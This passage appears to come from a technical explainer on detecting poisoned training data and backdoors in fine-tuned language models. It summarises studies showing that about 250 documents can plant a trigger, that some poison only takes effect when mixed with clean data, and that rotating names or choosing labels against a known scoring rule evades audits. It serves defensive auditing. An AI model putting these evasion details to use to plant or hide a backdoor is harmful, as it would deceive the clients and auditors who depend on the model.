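Every check described so far compares the trainer's weights with the weights that the declared recipe produces. If the poisoned examples are part of the declared data, the weights match. In the two-weight model, a trainer who declares the harmful target t = 3 ends the step with w₂ = 2.1. The auditor repeats the step with the same target, gets 2.1, and accepts. Checking more layers, checking more steps, or requiring an exact match doesn't help.

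The sampling formula gives the same answer, because the trainer has falsified no steps, so k is 0 and the chance of drawing a falsified step is also 0. Xia and colleagues included declared poison as a control in a simulation, and the simulated audit never rejected it. They had defined declared poison as breaking no rule, so the result illustrates the limit but does not measure it.

The client may unknowingly supply declared poison in its own data, or the trainer may add it. For example, the insurer's service might offer to mix in a few thousand general questions and answers so that the model keeps its other skills. If some of these are poisoned and the service lists them all in the recipe, every check passes.

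### What the re-run still settles

If an auditor has re-run every step with an exact match, the model came only from the declared starting model, settings and data. If the insurer later notices its model approving claims it should deny, the insurer can rule out a secret batch or an edit to the weights, and search its 20,000 letters for a phrase that the wrongly approved claims share. Without the re-run, failing to find such a phrase would mean little, because the trainer could have used letters it didn't declare.

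An audit of sampled steps settles this only for the steps it covers. The auditor also has to confirm that each batch came from the client's file. In the full protocol of Xia and colleagues, the client publishes the top hash of a tree built over its dataset, so the trainer can prove that a particular letter is in the dataset. Their prototype leaves this out and compares only the hashes and positions of batches.

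Donaghy and colleagues make the same distinction for OPEN-1B. Their audit can detect a backdoor planted with undisclosed data, but it doesn't remove biases that come from the disclosed data. They add that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present. This is too optimistic, because the audit establishes which texts the model was trained on, not what it learned from them, and nobody can read 400 billion tokens to find out.

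### How few examples are enough

A backdoor needs very little of that text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger followed by gibberish through the training data. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

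Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They found the same result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

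In the PoTS experiments, Seddik and colleagues needed to poison about 25% of their 500 examples, or 125, for a reliable refusal backdoor. If the count matters more than the share, 125 letters might also be enough among the insurer's 20,000, where they would make up 0.6%. An employee who read 200 letters at random would then have a 71% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the insurer had 200,000 letters, the chance would be 12%. The employee would also have to recognise the letter as poisoned.

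The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the attack. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and don't know whether complex behaviour takes more examples. In one set of experiments, the models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

### Why screening the data can miss the poison

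Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a screening monitor and still make a model misaligned, so software can read all of the declared data and still miss poisoning.

Some poison also has no effect until someone mixes it with clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request mentioned the name Michael, and none of the lists contained German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered 72% of everyday questions in German when they mentioned Michael, and none when they didn't.

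The poisoned lists always combine the name with the task of continuing a list, so training can link the German to either. It tends to choose the task, which never comes up in everyday questions. The clean lists contain the task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model, in which the share of the hidden behaviour that appears with the trigger is

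L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n꜀))

where nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%, while unrelated data leaves it at 3%. The equation doesn't cover every case. A second model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

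The number lists work only if the model that writes them and the model that learns from them start from the same weights. But the effect also appeared with ordinary text. The team fine-tuned models on 600 requests from "Michael" for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that went out of use after the 19th century. At most 10% of the models' replies to Michael then sounded as if they came from that century. When the team added 20,000 modern bird names for other users, the share rose to 72% for Qwen3-8B and 77% for Gemma-3-4b.

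Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, but their fine-tuning sets always included one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example. This gave their models some of the contrast that made the backdoors work here, which may explain the different results.

The evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, all trained on data built for the purpose. It still undermines the obvious test of fine-tuning a trial model on only the letters the insurer finds suspicious. That model may behave well even though the same letters plant a backdoor when mixed with the other 20,000.

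### Comparing the finished model with its base

An auditor can look for what the model learned from the data instead of searching the data itself. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) does this for poison that has no trigger phrase and affects a whole type of task. For example, the model might mention Guatemala whenever someone asks for a short poem. The auditor needs access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, but not to their weights or the training data.

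The method begins with 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model continues each prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and at every position the auditor compares the probabilities p and r that they give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ · KL(p ‖ m) + ½ · KL(r ‖ m), with m = (p + r)/2

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p · log(p/m) over all tokens. If the base model gives "approved" and "denied" 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.10. If the models give the same probabilities, D is 0. The auditor averages D over each task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

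Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so a high average doesn't prove poisoning. For each of the three tasks, the auditor therefore collects 90 replies from each model and looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's replies but never appear in the base model's. If such a string appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies, the auditor reports the model as poisoned.

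Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The method identified the right task for 56 of the Llama models and 61 of the Qwen models. Many of the misses were models on which the attack had barely worked. Among the 53 Llama models that produced the attacker's content in at least 60% of replies, the method identified the right task for 45. It also flagged one of 30 clean models because, after fine-tuning, that model wrote "make sure" in most of its summaries.

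These results depend on which tasks the auditor lists and how the auditor words them. When the team removed the poisoned task from the list, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean. When they reworded the instructions for that task, correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves became weaker. An attacker can also avoid detection by rotating among five names for the same thing, so that no name reaches 60%.

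The method complements the trigger scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues, which flagged none of 18 models poisoned in this way. But the method probably wouldn't find a backdoor that needs a secret phrase, since the candidate prompts wouldn't contain the phrase.

### Checking labels against a model that never saw them

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, look for poison in the data before training. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes, and an attack called FLIP that changes only the labels. Mislabeling 1,500 pictures made a classifier mistake 99.7% of trucks for deer when the test pictures contained a faint wave pattern.

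The audit passes every picture through DINOv2, a public image model that was not trained on these labels, and gets a list of numbers for each. It averages these lists within each class, drops the 20% of pictures farthest from the average, and averages again. A picture's score is its similarity to the closest class average minus its similarity to the average of the class on its label. If a truck labelled "deer" has a similarity of 0.8 to the average truck and 0.3 to the average deer, it scores 0.5. A correctly labelled truck usually scores 0. The auditor deletes the pictures with the highest scores and retrains the classifier.

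| Attack | Pictures deleted | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks taken for deer | 2,981 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Dogs taken for cats | 2,728 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

A classifier trained on correct labels also misclassifies 6.1% of dogs with the pattern as cats, so the audit removed most but not all of that attack's effect.

Using an outside model makes a large difference. Dey and Islam ran a related check, which compares each picture's label with those of the most similar pictures, on two sets of features. With features from the poisoned classifier, it ranked a wrongly labelled picture above a correctly labelled one 54.6% of the time in the dog attack, barely better than chance. With features from DINOv2, an outside model, it did so 96.7% of the time. The poisoned classifier had learned to fit the wrong labels, so its features no longer helped much to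 identify them.

Retraining also showed that a method with a higher detection score can be worse at removing an attack. On the dog attack, a published method called Confident Learning scored slightly higher than the audit by this ranking measure, 95.9% to 95.1%. But when each method deleted the same number of pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning, compared with 25.7% after the audit. The two results can differ because the ranking measure covers all 50,000 pictures, while only the few thousand ranked highest get deleted.

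When an attacker knew the audit's scoring rule and chose labels to evade it, the audit found only 1.4% of those labels. Dey and Islam could measure attack success after retraining because they had the trigger. A client doesn't have an attacker's trigger, so it can use retraining to compare audits on backdoors it planted itself, but not to confirm that its own data are now clean.

### A client whose data came from the web

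Suppose the insurer adds 5,000 sample letters from a public website to its own 20,000. Someone planted 125 of those 5,000, each containing the same odd phrase and paired with a reply that approves the claim. The insurer hashes all 25,000 letters and sends them to the service, which trains on exactly those letters.

| Check | Could it reveal the poison? |
|---|---|
| Re-running steps, blocks or final layers | No, the honest repeat gives the same weights |
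| Zero-knowledge proof of the training | No, the service followed the recipe |
| Searching the letters for repeated unusual phrases | Yes, if the attacker always used the same wording |
| Fine-tuning a trial model on suspicious letters alone | Perhaps not, because the clean letters are missing |
| Comparing each decision with those in similar letters | Possibly, but untested on text |
| Scanning the finished model for memorised triggers | Possibly, since the phrase is fixed |
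| Comparing the finished model with its base | Probably not, unless the poison affects a whole type of letter |

Searching for repeated phrases takes the least work of these and would probably succeed here, but it would fail if the trigger were a topic or a tone. Comparing decisions would apply Dey and Islam's method to text, with "approve" and "deny" as the labels and an outside language model to judge which letters are alike. The poisoned letters might resemble one another because of the shared phrase, so the insurer should compare each letter with the average approved letter and the average denied letter, not just with its nearest neighbours.

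If the insurer finds the 125 letters, it should delete them and have the service retrain from the base model, since training the poisoned model further doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. The new run needs its own audit, because the first audit covered only the old data. The insurer should also try the phrase on the new model. If the phrase still makes the model approve claims, either some poisoned letters remain or the backdoor came from the base model.
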